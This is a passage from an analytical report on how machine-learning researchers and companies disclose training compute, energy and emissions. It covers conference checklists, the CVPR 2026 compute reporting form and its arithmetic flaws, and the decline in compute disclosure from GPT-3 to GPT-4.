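Henderson and colleagues also tested image classifiers and found that FLOP counts often failed to correlate with the energy the models used. Schwartz and colleagues' 2019 paper *Green AI* had argued that researchers should judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy, and had proposed FLOP as the main measure of efficiency. Strubell and colleagues had likewise asked for a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware.

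The relationship between FLOP and energy looks much closer for large language models. Patterson and colleagues give both figures for the Evolved Transformer search and five large training runs, and the six rank in the same order by either measure. Each used between 18 and 41 megawatt-hours per 10²² FLOP. However, five of the six ran on Google's TPUs, and the choice of chip can matter more than this range suggests. The same paper reports that training Transformer Big took 316 kilowatt-hours on P100s in an average US data centre and 40 on TPU v2s at Google. A FLOP total is therefore a reasonable guide to the energy a large run used if the paper also names the chip.

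### Recent proposals for carbon reporting

Developers of prominent models disclosed more for a few years and then less. Luccioni and colleagues classified 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers published energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By early 2025, most new models came with neither these figures nor enough information to estimate them. In May 2025, such models accounted for 84% of the tokens processed by the 20 most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many developers' models.

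Luccioni and colleagues count a published training compute figure as indirect disclosure, because others can derive an estimate from it. They also count downloadable models, but these mainly help people measure the energy used to run a model, since people can't tell from the parameters how many tokens the developer trained on.

Research papers now report more than they did in 2019, though it is hard to say how much more. Chiu, who argued for routine carbon reporting at ICML 2026, counted what 1,000 papers from ICML 2025 disclosed. Of these, 57.3% gave compute metadata, 9.0% energy and 5.9% carbon emissions, and fewer than 2% gave all three. Chiu compares the 57.3% with the 17% that Henderson and colleagues found for compute. If compute metadata includes the type of hardware, as the term suggests, the 46% they found for hardware would be a fairer baseline, and the improvement would be modest.

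Chiu asks authors to report five things:

- total energy
- carbon emissions
- the carbon intensity of the local electricity grid
- data-centre overhead
- the region where the computing took place

None of these is a FLOP total or a number of chip-hours. A paper could report everything on the list and readers would still have to work back from energy to compute, which requires knowing the chip and how efficiently it ran. If So and colleagues had followed the list, Strubell and colleagues would not have needed to estimate the search's emissions, but the listed figures would not have shown how much compute the search took.

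The position paper *Carbon Footprint Reporting Should Be Routine in Machine Learning Research* responds to two main objections, the first being that measurement is too complicated. Chiu would accept approximate figures, because a tool that is accurate to within 20% can still reveal tenfold differences. That is reasonable for researchers who measure their own runs, but calculators that work from the chip, hours and location are less accurate. When Patterson and colleagues compared two of them with Google's figures, the results ranged from about half to 2.4 times the correct value.

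The second objection is that reporting could disadvantage researchers with fewer resources. A group in a country that burns a lot of coal would look wasteful through no fault of its own, since 1,000 GPU-hours emit about 6 kilograms in Quebec and 195 in Australia. Chiu therefore wants authors to report energy alongside carbon, and to restate emissions as if everyone used the same reference grid. This makes comparisons fairer, but the restated carbon figure is just the energy multiplied by a constant, which suggests that energy is the more useful number for comparing methods.

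Under Chiu's plan, conferences would start with optional fields, then publish aggregate statistics, and eventually expect full reporting for large runs. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, would immediately require every submitted paper to state its total emissions. They used a language model to review all 5,285 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025. About 40% reported computational cost in some form, and about 1% mentioned environmental impact. They chose the model because its answers agreed with those of larger models on 200 papers, which is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

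Many of these papers use commercial language models, and their authors would face much the same problem as Strubell and colleagues did. Estimating the operations needed to run a model requires its number of active parameters, which almost no commercial developer publishes. McGinness and colleagues suggest assuming 50 billion, roughly the number in the open model DeepSeek-v4-pro, because that model scored about as well as the best commercial models in early 2026. Models with similar scores can differ greatly in size, and McGinness and colleagues expect the result to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

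## What checklists have achieved at language and machine-learning conferences

When Epoch AI's researchers made their call in 2023, several conferences were already asking about compute in checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2018 and required it from 2019. The main conferences on natural language processing (NLP) followed in 2020. A much larger share of NLP papers now name their hardware, but most still don't include enough detail to work out how much compute the research took.

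### Why a score needs a budget

The NLP checklist grew out of an argument about fair comparison that Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) made in *Show Your Work*. Researchers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and publish the score of the best version. A group that can train more versions will tend to find a better one, so a higher score may come from a larger budget rather than a better method.

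Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two programs that rate the sentiment of sentences: logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network. The network's best accuracy was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. But a researcher with time for fewer than ten attempts would, on average, have done better with logistic regression. The best network also took longer to train, at 39 seconds on a GPU, while the best logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

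They worked out the effect of a smaller budget from the 50 scores they already had. If V is the score of one random attempt, the expected best score from n attempts is

Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where v runs over the recorded scores. The power n appears because the best of n attempts is no higher than v only if all n are. If one attempt in ten reaches a certain score, a group that makes a single attempt has a 10% chance of reaching it, and a group that makes 20 has an 88% chance.

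*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) proves that this estimate is, on average, lower than the result n different attempts would produce, because the formula can count the same recorded attempt more than once. Researchers still have good reason to report how many attempts they made, since the fault is in the statistic.

Dodge and colleagues applied the method to BiDAF, a widely used question-answering model, and found that it needed about 18 GPU-days of random search before its expected score matched the published one. Its developers may have used less compute if they tuned it by hand, but they didn't report their tuning. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers with modelling experiments from EMNLP 2018, an NLP conference. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 18% described the computing infrastructure, 14% gave a run time and 10% gave the number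 of attempts.

The proposed checklist covered run time, the number of tuning attempts and the number of GPUs. Multiplying these gives the GPU-hours spent on tuning, which is often a large part of development compute. A version of the checklist became the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which had separate items for infrastructure, run time, parameters and search attempts.

The NLP conferences later moved to a broader Responsible NLP Research checklist with 23 questions, many about ethics and data. One item, C1, now covers model size, computational budget and computing infrastructure together. An author who reports the model size and the type of GPU but not the computational budget has to decide whether to answer yes.

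### The NeurIPS question and three answers to it

NeurIPS asks whether the paper gives enough information on computer resources to reproduce each experiment. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification. The guidelines under the question tell them to provide more:

- the type of worker (CPU or GPU) and whether it was in an internal cluster or at a cloud provider, with memory and storage
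- the compute for each experimental run, and an estimate of the total
- whether the whole project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs

The third guideline doesn't fit the question very well. Reproducing the successful runs doesn't require knowing about the failed ones, so an author can truthfully answer yes and leave out development compute. The guideline also covers only whether there was more compute, not how much. None of the three guidelines mentions FLOP.

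Rincón, González and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction*, answered yes. They trained models that predict how atoms arrange themselves in a crystal, on one to seven GPUs per run, and they name the chip and its memory. They give training times for their own model on each data set but state that they do not report the compute used in preliminary development. This arguably satisfies the third guideline, because it discloses that preliminary development used compute, but readers can't tell whether it was much less or much more than the compute they report.

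The second "yes" answer comes from *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026), a NeurIPS paper on the mistakes that people and vision models make. Its appendix, which is more detailed than most, reports that the main analysis took about 50 minutes on two processor cores for each of 1,650 tables of errors, or "approximately 1,375 core-hours in total". Simulations took another 10 to 20 CPU-hours, and one test took about one GPU-hour. The appendix doesn't mention preliminary or failed runs. The main total also looks wrong, since 1,650 × 50 minutes is 1,375 hours of running time, which on two cores is 2,750 core-hours. Anyone can find the discrepancy from the published inputs, but apparently nobody did during review.

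*Field Codes for Distributed Coupling Samplers and Certified Empirical Transport* (2026), a mostly theoretical paper, answers no to the checklist question about compute. It does not yet give the type of worker, memory, run time or total compute, but says it will add them with the code after acceptance. Readers learn more from this answer than from a vague yes, but if the details arrive only after acceptance, reviewers can't use them to judge whether a comparison was fair.

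Three papers are too few to show how common such answers are. For NeurIPS as a whole, Henderson and colleagues found that 45% of papers reported run times in 2019, the first year of the compulsory checklist. McGinness and colleagues found that 40% reported any computational cost in 2025. Because these figures measure different things, they don't show a decline, but they give little sign of a large improvement either.

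### What NLP papers now report

In *Reproducibility in NLP*, the first large study of the NLP checklist, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. More authors said they reported efficiency, hyperparameters and summary statistics than had done so in papers checked by hand before the checklist existed. Reporting may have stopped increasing after that.

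The comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect, because it sets what authors claimed against what readers had found in earlier papers. The two can differ a lot. Magnusson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of NeurIPS 2019 by Pineau and colleagues, in which authors said that 38.8% of submissions came with code. The figure dropped to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, a study from August 2026, avoids this problem by looking at the papers themselves. Chen, Bao and colleagues collected 13,921 main-conference papers from 2020 to 2025 from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading NLP conferences. They removed introductions and related-work sections, which often describe other people's hardware, and had a language model, DeepSeek-v3.2, extract the models and numbers of GPUs used for each paper. They then matched the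 GPU names to a catalogue of chips and discarded vague ones such as "GPU servers".

To test the extraction, they annotated 400 papers by hand. Two people independently annotated 120 of these and agreed on the GPU model in 91% of cases and on the count in 88%. About 87% of the language model's entries matched the hand annotations on both chip and count, and it found 89% of the entries in the hand annotations. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.88, or 0.93 for the chip's name alone.

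The extraction is accurate enough for broad trends. But Chen and colleagues took most of the 400 papers from EMNLP 2025, choosing ones whose authors had answered yes to C1, so the extraction may do worse on older papers or on those that mention hardware only in passing.

From 2020 to 2025, the share of papers naming at least one identifiable GPU model rose from about 30% to 57%, and the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. Over the whole period, 41.6% of EMNLP papers and 40.0% of ACL papers gave both, but only 24.6% of NAACL papers did.

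It is hard to say how much of this rise the checklists caused. The NLP checklist arrived in the first year of the data, and all three conferences adopted one, so there is no good comparison group. The rise may also reflect changes in research, since more groups now train or adapt large models and have more reason to describe their hardware. The 2018 sample offers a rough earlier baseline, but its 18% for infrastructure represents nine papers, and sampling error alone would allow a true figure from 10% to 30%.

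The share of GPU users who disclosed their hardware is also higher than 57%, because the other 43% includes papers that used no GPUs. Some of those papers used commercial language models over the internet. Their experiments may have taken a lot of compute, but they ran on a company's chips, so the researchers may not know how much.

### Why a list of GPUs is not a measure of compute

Readers who know which GPUs a group used can estimate its maximum computing speed, but not how long it computed. Chen and colleagues are careful to measure only speed. Their measure, "reported capability", is the number of GPUs in a paper's largest set-up multiplied by the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, expressed in FLOP/s.

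In 2025 the median was 1,248 trillion FLOP/s, which four NVIDIA A100 chips can reach. At 40% utilisation, four A100s perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour and 1.3 × 10²¹ in 30 days. Two papers with the same hardware could therefore differ by a factor of 720 in compute and still get the same value. The measure also counts only the largest set-up, so a paper with one experiment on eight GPUs gets the same value as a paper with a hundred such experiments.

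Chen and colleagues audited 240 papers that reported GPU use, 15 from each conference in each year. They looked for any indication of how much compute was used, such as a duration, a number of runs or a count of tokens. Only 92 papers (38.3%) included any. Those papers reported different measures, which the researchers generally couldn't convert into a common unit like GPU-hours without further assumptions.

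The audit covered only the passages the language model extracted, so it would have missed a run time stated elsewhere in the paper. Taken at face value, the result is still discouraging, because if about half of all papers name a GPU and 38% of those say anything about consumption, only about one NLP paper in five reports both.

### Unequal access and citations

The partial data show large differences in hardware between papers. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by reported hardware capability accounted for between 84% and 90% of the total. After adjusting for year, conference and topic, papers with at least one industry author reported about 85% more capability than papers with none.

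Citations were much less concentrated, with the same fifth of papers receiving 27% to 32% of them. Of these papers, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the rest. In a model that also adjusted for team size and the number of organisations, ten times the capability was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding capability to the model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. With a different citation ranking, the estimate fell to 1.3 points and the interval included zero.

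The link between compute and citations may be stronger than the weak link between hardware and citations suggests. Reported hardware capability is a noisy proxy for the compute a project used, and this kind of noise tends to make a relationship look weaker. Researchers would need the compute figures that most authors leave out to measure the size of this effect.

The citation analysis also rests on 2,194 papers that gave both a GPU model and a count, which most papers from those years didn't. If universities and companies differed in how often they reported, the comparison between them could be misleading. Chen and colleagues tested this and found no clear difference. The estimated effect of having an industry author on the chance of naming a GPU was −0.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.7.

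This is reassuring, but the test can't detect whether authors decide to report based on how much compute they used. If companies described their ordinary experiments but omitted their largest clusters, the true gap would be wider than 85%, even if companies and universities reported equally often. If groups with a single GPU don't mention it, the typical paper will seem to have used more compute than it did. Changes over time are uncertain for the same reason. Median capability rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, mostly because of newer chips and larger set-ups, but the share of papers supplying the data also more than tripled.

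In an earlier study, *The compute divide in machine learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) ask whether unequal access to compute threatens academics' contribution to the field and ability to scrutinise it. Chen and colleagues cite this study on the advantages of elite institutions. In another earlier study, Hao and colleagues, whose survey suggested that papers often understate GPU counts, found that GPU resources were associated with publication outcomes and citations for papers on foundation models.

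The weak association between GPU count and citations does little to answer Besiroglu and colleagues' concern, because it covers only papers accepted at a leading conference. The sample leaves out experiments that groups couldn't afford and papers that reviewers rejected for testing only small models. The compute divide may have most of its effect earlier, when researchers choose what to study.

### The burden on authors and the lack of enforcement

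Authors could reasonably object that checklists take time, and that compute is one of many things they have to report. The original NLP checklist had 19 items, the current one has 23 questions, and the NeurIPS checklist has 16. Authors answer them close to a deadline. Magnusson and colleagues recommended letting authors submit code and appendices a week after the paper. This would also help with compute figures, which authors often put in an appendix.

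Reporting compute for the final experiments seems to be a small burden. Most authors who answered Hao and colleagues' survey could supply GPU-hours. Development compute is harder to report because someone has to keep records from the start of a project, including for runs that nobody expects to publish. A rough estimate would still be much better than nothing, and NeurIPS asks only for an estimate of the total.

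Leaving details out can also shift work to readers. *Reproducibility Beyond the Research Community* (2022) describes a class in which students new to NLP tried to reproduce published results. The organisers had chosen papers that they could reproduce within two hours of setup. The students' technical skill had only a small effect on how they fared, which suggests that the material authors provide may matter more. Storks and colleagues continued this work in 2023 with *NLP Reproducibility for All*, another study of beginners. Neither study is about compute figures in particular, and the hours readers spend are not a measure of the work that reporting requires of authors.

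The bigger weakness is that authors lose very little by not reporting. The NLP Reproducibility Checklist required them to say whether a paper included each item, but not to include it. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, a no answer was associated with an acceptance rate only 0.7 percentage points below average. Submissions with more yes answers were generally accepted more often, but those with a yes for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered yes to everything without checking, and that reviewers judged the papers on their contents.

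NeurIPS is similarly lenient. Its guidelines warn authors that reviewers will look unfavorably on a "no" to the general question about reproducibility, but they include no such warning for the question about compute.

In 2025, EMNLP made the checklists of all accepted papers public. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed the 3,214 checklists from the main track and the secondary track, Findings. They examined 2,074 explanations for "no" answers in the main track, and about 45% were blank or had at most ten words. Word count is a crude measure of quality, since a good answer such as "We used 300 A100-hours in total" would count as short. The checklist's section on computational experiments, which includes C1, had the smallest share of blank or short explanations.

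Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. Jinnath and Zhao found them in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, or 15.5%, although their abstract gives 6%. In a typical case, authors said they had neither used nor created data sets or other research materials, and then said they had documented them. A simple automatic check would catch this before submission. The papers had all been accepted and, as far as Jinnath and Zhao know, their authors had been told that the answers would become public, so publicity alone wasn't enough to make them careful.

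Even careful checklist answers are hard to analyze in bulk, because authors write them as free text or point to a section of the paper. Chen and colleagues processed about 274 million tokens to find the type and number of GPUs used in each paper. A form with a separate field for each detail would have made most of that work unnecessary, and CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, now requires one.

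## The compute reporting form at CVPR 2026

CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, is the largest conference in its field. The June 2026 meeting in Denver received 16,092 submissions, 24% more than the year before (CVPR, 2026). The organisers required a Compute Reporting Form with every submission and described the scheme as experimental in the author guidelines.

The form is a PDF whose fields software can read directly. AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026* lists six chairs of the Compute Reporting Committee, including Emma Strubell, who led the 2019 carbon estimate; Sasha Luccioni, who led the study of how that estimate spread; and Roy Schwartz, lead author of *Green AI*. Despite the chairs' expertise, authors could meet the requirement without reporting any training compute, and CVPR promised not to show the forms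 to reviewers.

### What the form asks for

| Section | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips, memory, storage and type of infrastructure | Mandatory |
| 2 | Compute for the main result, and improvement over a baseline | Optional, "highly encouraged" |
| 3 | Development compute | Optional |
| 4 | Anonymised training logs | Optional |
| 5 | Confirmation of accuracy, and comments | Mandatory |

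According to CVPR's guidelines, the two mandatory sections take about five minutes to complete. In Section 1, authors report the type and number of GPUs, the memory of each, the processor and its cores, and whether the machines belonged to a cloud provider. Authors who used several kinds of hardware report the one they used most. A group that did most of its work on 8 GPUs and a few large runs on 64 would therefore report only the 8, unless it added a comment.

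Section 2 covers one comparison, between the authors' best model and the strongest baseline, the best earlier method they compare against. Authors give the size of the model, the size of the training set, the number of epochs (passes through the training set) and the total compute. They can state compute in FLOP or in "GPU+CPU hours", a unit the form doesn't define precisely. A ten-hour job on one GPU and 16 processor cores totals 20 hours if the processor counts once and 170 if each core counts separately.

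Section 3 covers development compute in much more detail than NeurIPS does. Authors can divide their total hours among eight categories, including hyperparameter search, failed experiments and debugging, and can state how many configurations they tried. With enough responses, CVPR could estimate how total compute relates to that of the final run in different kinds of research. Patterson and colleagues had hoped somebody would make such an estimate.

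The logs in Section 4 come from Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs. They can show how busy the GPUs were, so the committee could use measured utilisation instead of a guess. CVPR supplied a tool that removes names, email addresses and file paths from the logs but leaves the performance data unchanged.

### Who sees the answers

CVPR did not show the forms to reviewers or area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee the reviews). It promised to publish only aggregated results and to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. The conference ended on 7 June 2026, so it should delete the links around 7 December.

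This separation makes honest answers more likely. If reviewers saw the forms, a university group might worry about looking under-resourced, and a company about looking wasteful. But reviewers also can't use the figures to judge whether a new method beat its baseline through a larger compute budget, the problem that led Dodge and colleagues to propose a checklist. Readers have the same problem after publication unless the paper includes the figures. CVPR can use the form to learn how compute varies across the field, but the form doesn't do what *Please Report Your Compute* asked for.

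CVPR could have kept the forms from reviewers and published those of accepted papers, much as EMNLP did with its checklists in 2025. In *The Hidden Cost of AI Research*, a forum user called root asked whether reviewers should see the disclosures during evaluation or only after acceptance. Publishing the forms of accepted papers seems worthwhile, though it would probably have led more companies to withhold their figures, leaving CVPR with less information about the largest projects.

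Deleting the links also means that after December nobody will be able to test whether the papers that used the most compute became the most influential, because citations take years to accumulate.

### The clarification before the deadline

The original rules seem to have required more than the current ones. According to root, they included a mandatory section on the minimum compute needed to reproduce a paper's core results, and the estimated completion time was 10 to 15 minutes. Three weeks before the deadline for supplementary materials, CVPR issued a clarification that made Section 2 optional because some authors might not have time to gather the data. The form still gives that estimate, although its mandatory part now takes five minutes.

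The clarification also let authors opt out of reporting, though they still had to submit a form. They could explain in the comments that they lacked time or that proprietary constraints, competitive considerations or institutional policies prevented them from reporting. The guidelines mention such explanations mainly for the optional sections, but the clarification refers to "computational data" in general, so an author could reasonably have read it as permission to leave out the hardware too. Neither document names a penalty for failing to submit a form.

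The conference had good reason to relent, because authors had not known at the start of their projects that they would need these records. It also made sense to ask authors why they withheld figures, since their answers could help the conference design a better form. For example, earlier notice would help authors who lacked time, but not those whose employers banned disclosure.

The missing answers are unlikely to be a random sample. Proprietary and competitive reasons for opting out apply mostly to companies, which have many of the largest clusters. If companies opted out more often than universities, the data would understate how much compute the top of the field uses. The chairs' message in the CVPR (2026) conference programme describes the scheme as "inviting authors to disclose" their resources, which is accurate given the opt-out.

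One completed form shows how little an author could report. It accompanies a CVPR workshop paper on the website of the Computer Vision Foundation (CVF), which co-sponsors the conference. The form lists one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory on a shared cluster, and gives the system memory and storage as unknown. Every field for compute is blank, as are the comments box and the fields for model size, training data, baseline and development hours.

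The form names ptflops as the tool for counting FLOP but gives no FLOP figure. That may be the menu's default, in which case software that reads the forms could mistake defaults for answers. Someone estimating the paper's compute would learn from the form that the work used an A100, but not whether the GPU ran for an hour or for months.

This is a single form from a workshop rather than the main conference, so it can't show how common such answers were. But the authors gave an answer in every applicable part of Section 1 and ticked the box to confirm the form's accuracy.

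### Hours per percentage point

CVPR offered three awards to encourage fuller answers. Authors who completed Sections 1 to 3 could win two awards for efficiency, the "Efficient CVPR" Badge and the "CVPR Compute Gold Star". The "CVPR Compute Transparency Champion" award was for good training logs and required authors to complete every section.

For the two efficiency awards, the form proposes dividing compute by the improvement over the baseline. Its example uses FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, on which lower scores are better. The new method scores 2.01, the baseline scores 4.85, and the new method took 1,000 hours:

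|2.01 − 4.85| ÷ 4.85 × 100 ≈ 58.55% improvement

1,000 ÷ 58.55 ≈ 17.08 hours per percentage point

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on whether authors report accuracy or error rate. Suppose a method takes 1,000 hours and raises accuracy from 90% to 95%. That is a relative improvement of 5.6%, or 180 hours per percent of improvement. The same method cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, a relative improvement of 50%, or 20 hours per percent. Reporting error rate instead of accuracy could therefore make the method look nine times as efficient.

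The baseline matters just as much. If the baseline in CVPR's example had had an FID of 2.20, the method's improvement would have been 8.6% and its ratio about 116 hours per point. The same method would have looked almost seven times less efficient. The form's instructions call for the strongest baseline, which makes it harder to pick an easy one. But this also means that researchers will tend to get worse ratios on problems where others have already made a lot of progress than on neglected ones.

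The form has no field for the baseline's compute. If two methods each take 1,000 hours and improve on their baselines by the same amount, they get the same ratio, even if one baseline was trained for 10 hours and the other for 10,000. A method that matches the baseline's score with a tenth of the compute is clearly more efficient, but its improvement is zero, so its ratio is undefined.

The ratio also favors small projects. On the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for language models, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times lowers it by about 21%. Compute per percentage point is therefore roughly five times as high for the larger run, even if both use the same method. Something similar probably happens in vision, where further gains also tend to take more compute, so the ratio would reward people for stopping early.

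The formula also mistakenly counts a worse result as an improvement. It takes the absolute value of the difference in scores so that it works for measures like FID, on which lower is better, but this removes the distinction between gains and losses. If the new method had scored 4.85 and the baseline 2.01, the formula would give an "improvement" of 141% and a ratio of 7.1 hours per point, which is better than the ratio in the original example.

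CVPR intended to compare papers only within similar task categories and allowed the committee to use other criteria. A competent committee would catch the worst of these problems. But even within a category such as object detection, papers can use different data sets, measures and baselines, so their ratios may not be comparable. A better measure would compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same score.

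The awards may also have skewed the data. Researchers with efficient papers had a reason to complete the optional sections, while those with compute-heavy papers had little to gain unless they wanted to submit logs. Understating the hours would have improved the ratio, and without logs the committee had little to check the hours against. The closing press release lists winners for papers, demonstrations and art, but none for compute.

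### The training formula

For authors who prefer FLOP, the form gives this rule:

training compute = FLOP per forward pass × training samples × epochs × 3

This agrees with the standard derivation, but the form counts the 3 as one part each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the "gradient update". The backward pass actually accounts for two of the three parts, and updating the parameters takes very little compute.

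The wrong explanation can lead to a wrong total. To save memory, researchers often process several batches before they update the parameters. An author who did this with eight batches at a time might conclude from the form that the update takes an eighth as much compute and multiply by 2.1, when the correct factor is still about 3. A factor of 3 is too high for an author who trains only the last layer of an existing network, which is common in vision. The backward pass can then stop at that layer, so training takes hardly more compute than the forward pass, and the formula overstates the total almost threefold.

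Authors also have to know that "per forward pass" means per image, because the rule multiplies this figure by the number of samples. The form's sample code for ptflops processes one image, but its code for another counting tool, the DeepSpeed profiler, processes a whole batch. With a batch of 256, an author who used the DeepSpeed figure would overstate training compute by a factor of 256.

The form's own example values don't fit the formula. They are 4.0 × 10¹² FLOP per forward pass, 50,000 samples and 100 epochs, which give

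4.0 × 10¹² × 50,000 × 100 × 3 = 6.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The form's example value for training compute is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is exactly what the formula gives if the 50,000 samples are left out. Including them gives 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an A100 would need about ten seconds for the smaller number and 134 hours for the larger one. The values may only be placeholders to show the format, but authors were supposed to learn from the form how to report compute, and anyone who used the values to check a calculation would have been confused.

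The form asks for the inputs as well as the total, so the committee can redo the multiplication on every fully completed form and correct errors that the total alone would not reveal.

### GPU count and acceptance

CVPR presented highlights from the forms at the conference. *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026*, a summary of an article by the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart (2026), gives an average of 4 GPUs per researcher and 40 gigabytes of memory per project. The units are doubtful, because the form asks for GPUs per paper and memory per GPU. The type of average also matters, because a median of 4 would match what Hao and colleagues found for foundation models, while a mean of 4 would suggest that few papers at CVPR used large clusters.

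*61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's newsletter, reports that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count", but it gives no figures, so the strength of the correlation is unclear. With forms from all 16,092 submissions, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant, although it would explain only 0.04% of the variation in outcomes. Acceptance rates at each level of hardware, compared with the overall rate of 25.3%, would help show whether the effect is large.

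If the correlation is substantial, it fills an important gap, because studies of published papers leave out rejected submissions, which CVPR's data includes. Authors also submitted the forms before CVPR made its decisions, so acceptance can't have affected what they reported.

Weaker evidence from language research points in the same direction. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* extends its analysis to 9,917 papers from the secondary track, Findings. The median number of GPUs was lower in Findings than in the main track. Findings authors reported both the model and the number of their GPUs slightly more often (42.2% of papers against 38.5%), so the main track doesn't seem to have favoured papers for disclosing their hardware.

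The attendee's explanation is that groups with more GPUs can run more experiments and are therefore more likely to find something that works. This is plausible, and it fits what Dodge and colleagues showed about repeated attempts. But several other explanations would produce the same correlation:

- Groups with many GPUs may also have more experienced researchers, more engineers and better data.
- Reviewers may prefer large experiments. They didn't see the forms, but they could see the size of the experiments in the paper.
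- Popular topics such as video generation may need more GPUs and also have higher acceptance rates.

Four of the five papers that won best-paper prizes or honourable mentions at CVPR 2026 had authors at Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Meta or Microsoft. The fifth, ChordEdit, came from a team whose first and corresponding authors were undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology. They ran experiments on old Titan graphics cards, according to 雷峰网's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026), a Chinese report on the opening ceremony. ChordEdit alone can't refute a correlation across thousands of papers. It also edits images without any training, so it needed much less hardware than building a video generator would. A fair comparison of acceptance rates would have to account for topic.

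Whether compute causes acceptance or only correlates with it matters because CVPR's clarification says a strong relationship could support government programmes that give under-resourced institutions more compute. If GPU counts mostly reflect experience and staffing, such programmes would improve acceptance less than the correlation implies. CVPR could partly test this by comparing papers from the same author, since one person could submit up to 25. If an author's papers with more GPUs did better than those with fewer, experience would be a less likely explanation. The chairs would have to make this comparison before they delete the links.

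Even if done carefully, this analysis would describe hardware rather than compute, because Section 1 doesn't cover how long the chips ran. Only the optional sections do, so the amount of compute data depends on how many authors complete them. If authors completed Section 2 for 20% of submissions, CVPR would have compute figures for about 3,200 papers. That collection would be unusually large but self-selected, so the committee would need to compare the hardware used by authors who answered with that used by authors who didn't.

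### The promised report and the 2027 rules

CVPR's chairs promised the community in the conference programme a full report on the compute data after the meeting. The most useful parts would be the response rate for each section and the reasons for opting out, because they would help show how far any average applies to the whole field.

In the CVPR 2027 author guidelines, neither the overview of new policies nor its summary of the reasons for rejecting a paper without review mentions a compute form. The pilot may still be continuing, since an overview of new policies could leave out a form in its second year. But the overview repeats the limit of 25 submissions per author, which also dates from 2026, so the omission is some evidence that compute reporting has at least become less of a priority.

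The 2027 guidelines do introduce another required disclosure, a short statement in every paper saying how its authors used large language models or that they used none. CVPR will reject papers without this statement.

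## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: why companies stopped publishing compute

CVPR accepted competitive considerations as a reason for withholding compute figures. Companies that train the largest language models don't need permission to withhold theirs, because they usually announce these models in reports they publish themselves. OpenAI published full compute figures for GPT-3 in 2020 but none for GPT-4 in 2023. Google also disclosed less over the same period.

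### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list the training compute of eight versions of GPT-3, from 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest to 3.14 × 10²³ for the largest. Their table also gives the number of parameters, training tokens and operations per parameter per token, so anyone can redo the multiplication. They leave out attention, which they say typically takes less than 10% of the total.

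The table also covers nine models from other developers, including versions of Google's BERT and T5. OpenAI's researchers could calculate the training compute for these models from their sizes and the number of tokens they were trained on. For T5 they used 3 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, because only half of T5's parameters process each token. Training the largest T5 took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth as much as GPT-3, so readers could see how much of GPT-3's advantage might come from scale.

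OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Even so, one of the report's main results is about compute. OpenAI trained small models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, fitted a curve to their losses, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the big run began. The curve was

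L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. In the published charts, GPT-4's compute is set to 1. Dividing every value of C by the same number changes a but leaves b and c alone. Readers can therefore see how quickly the loss fell as compute grew, but not how much compute any of the models took.

The last clear compute figure for this line of Google models is for PaLM, from 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version, roughly eight times the figure for GPT-3. It also lists compute for LaMDA, another Google model, and for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Google did not disclose even the parameter count of PaLM 2, PaLM's 2023 successor, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what developers make public. The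 index's 2025 edition gave Gemini 2.5 no points for basic information about the model and one out of nine for compute.

Google has been more open about smaller models. *Gemma* (2024), its report on a family of downloadable models, states that Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 4,096 of its TPU v5e chips and the 2-billion-parameter version on 512.

### What a competitor could work out

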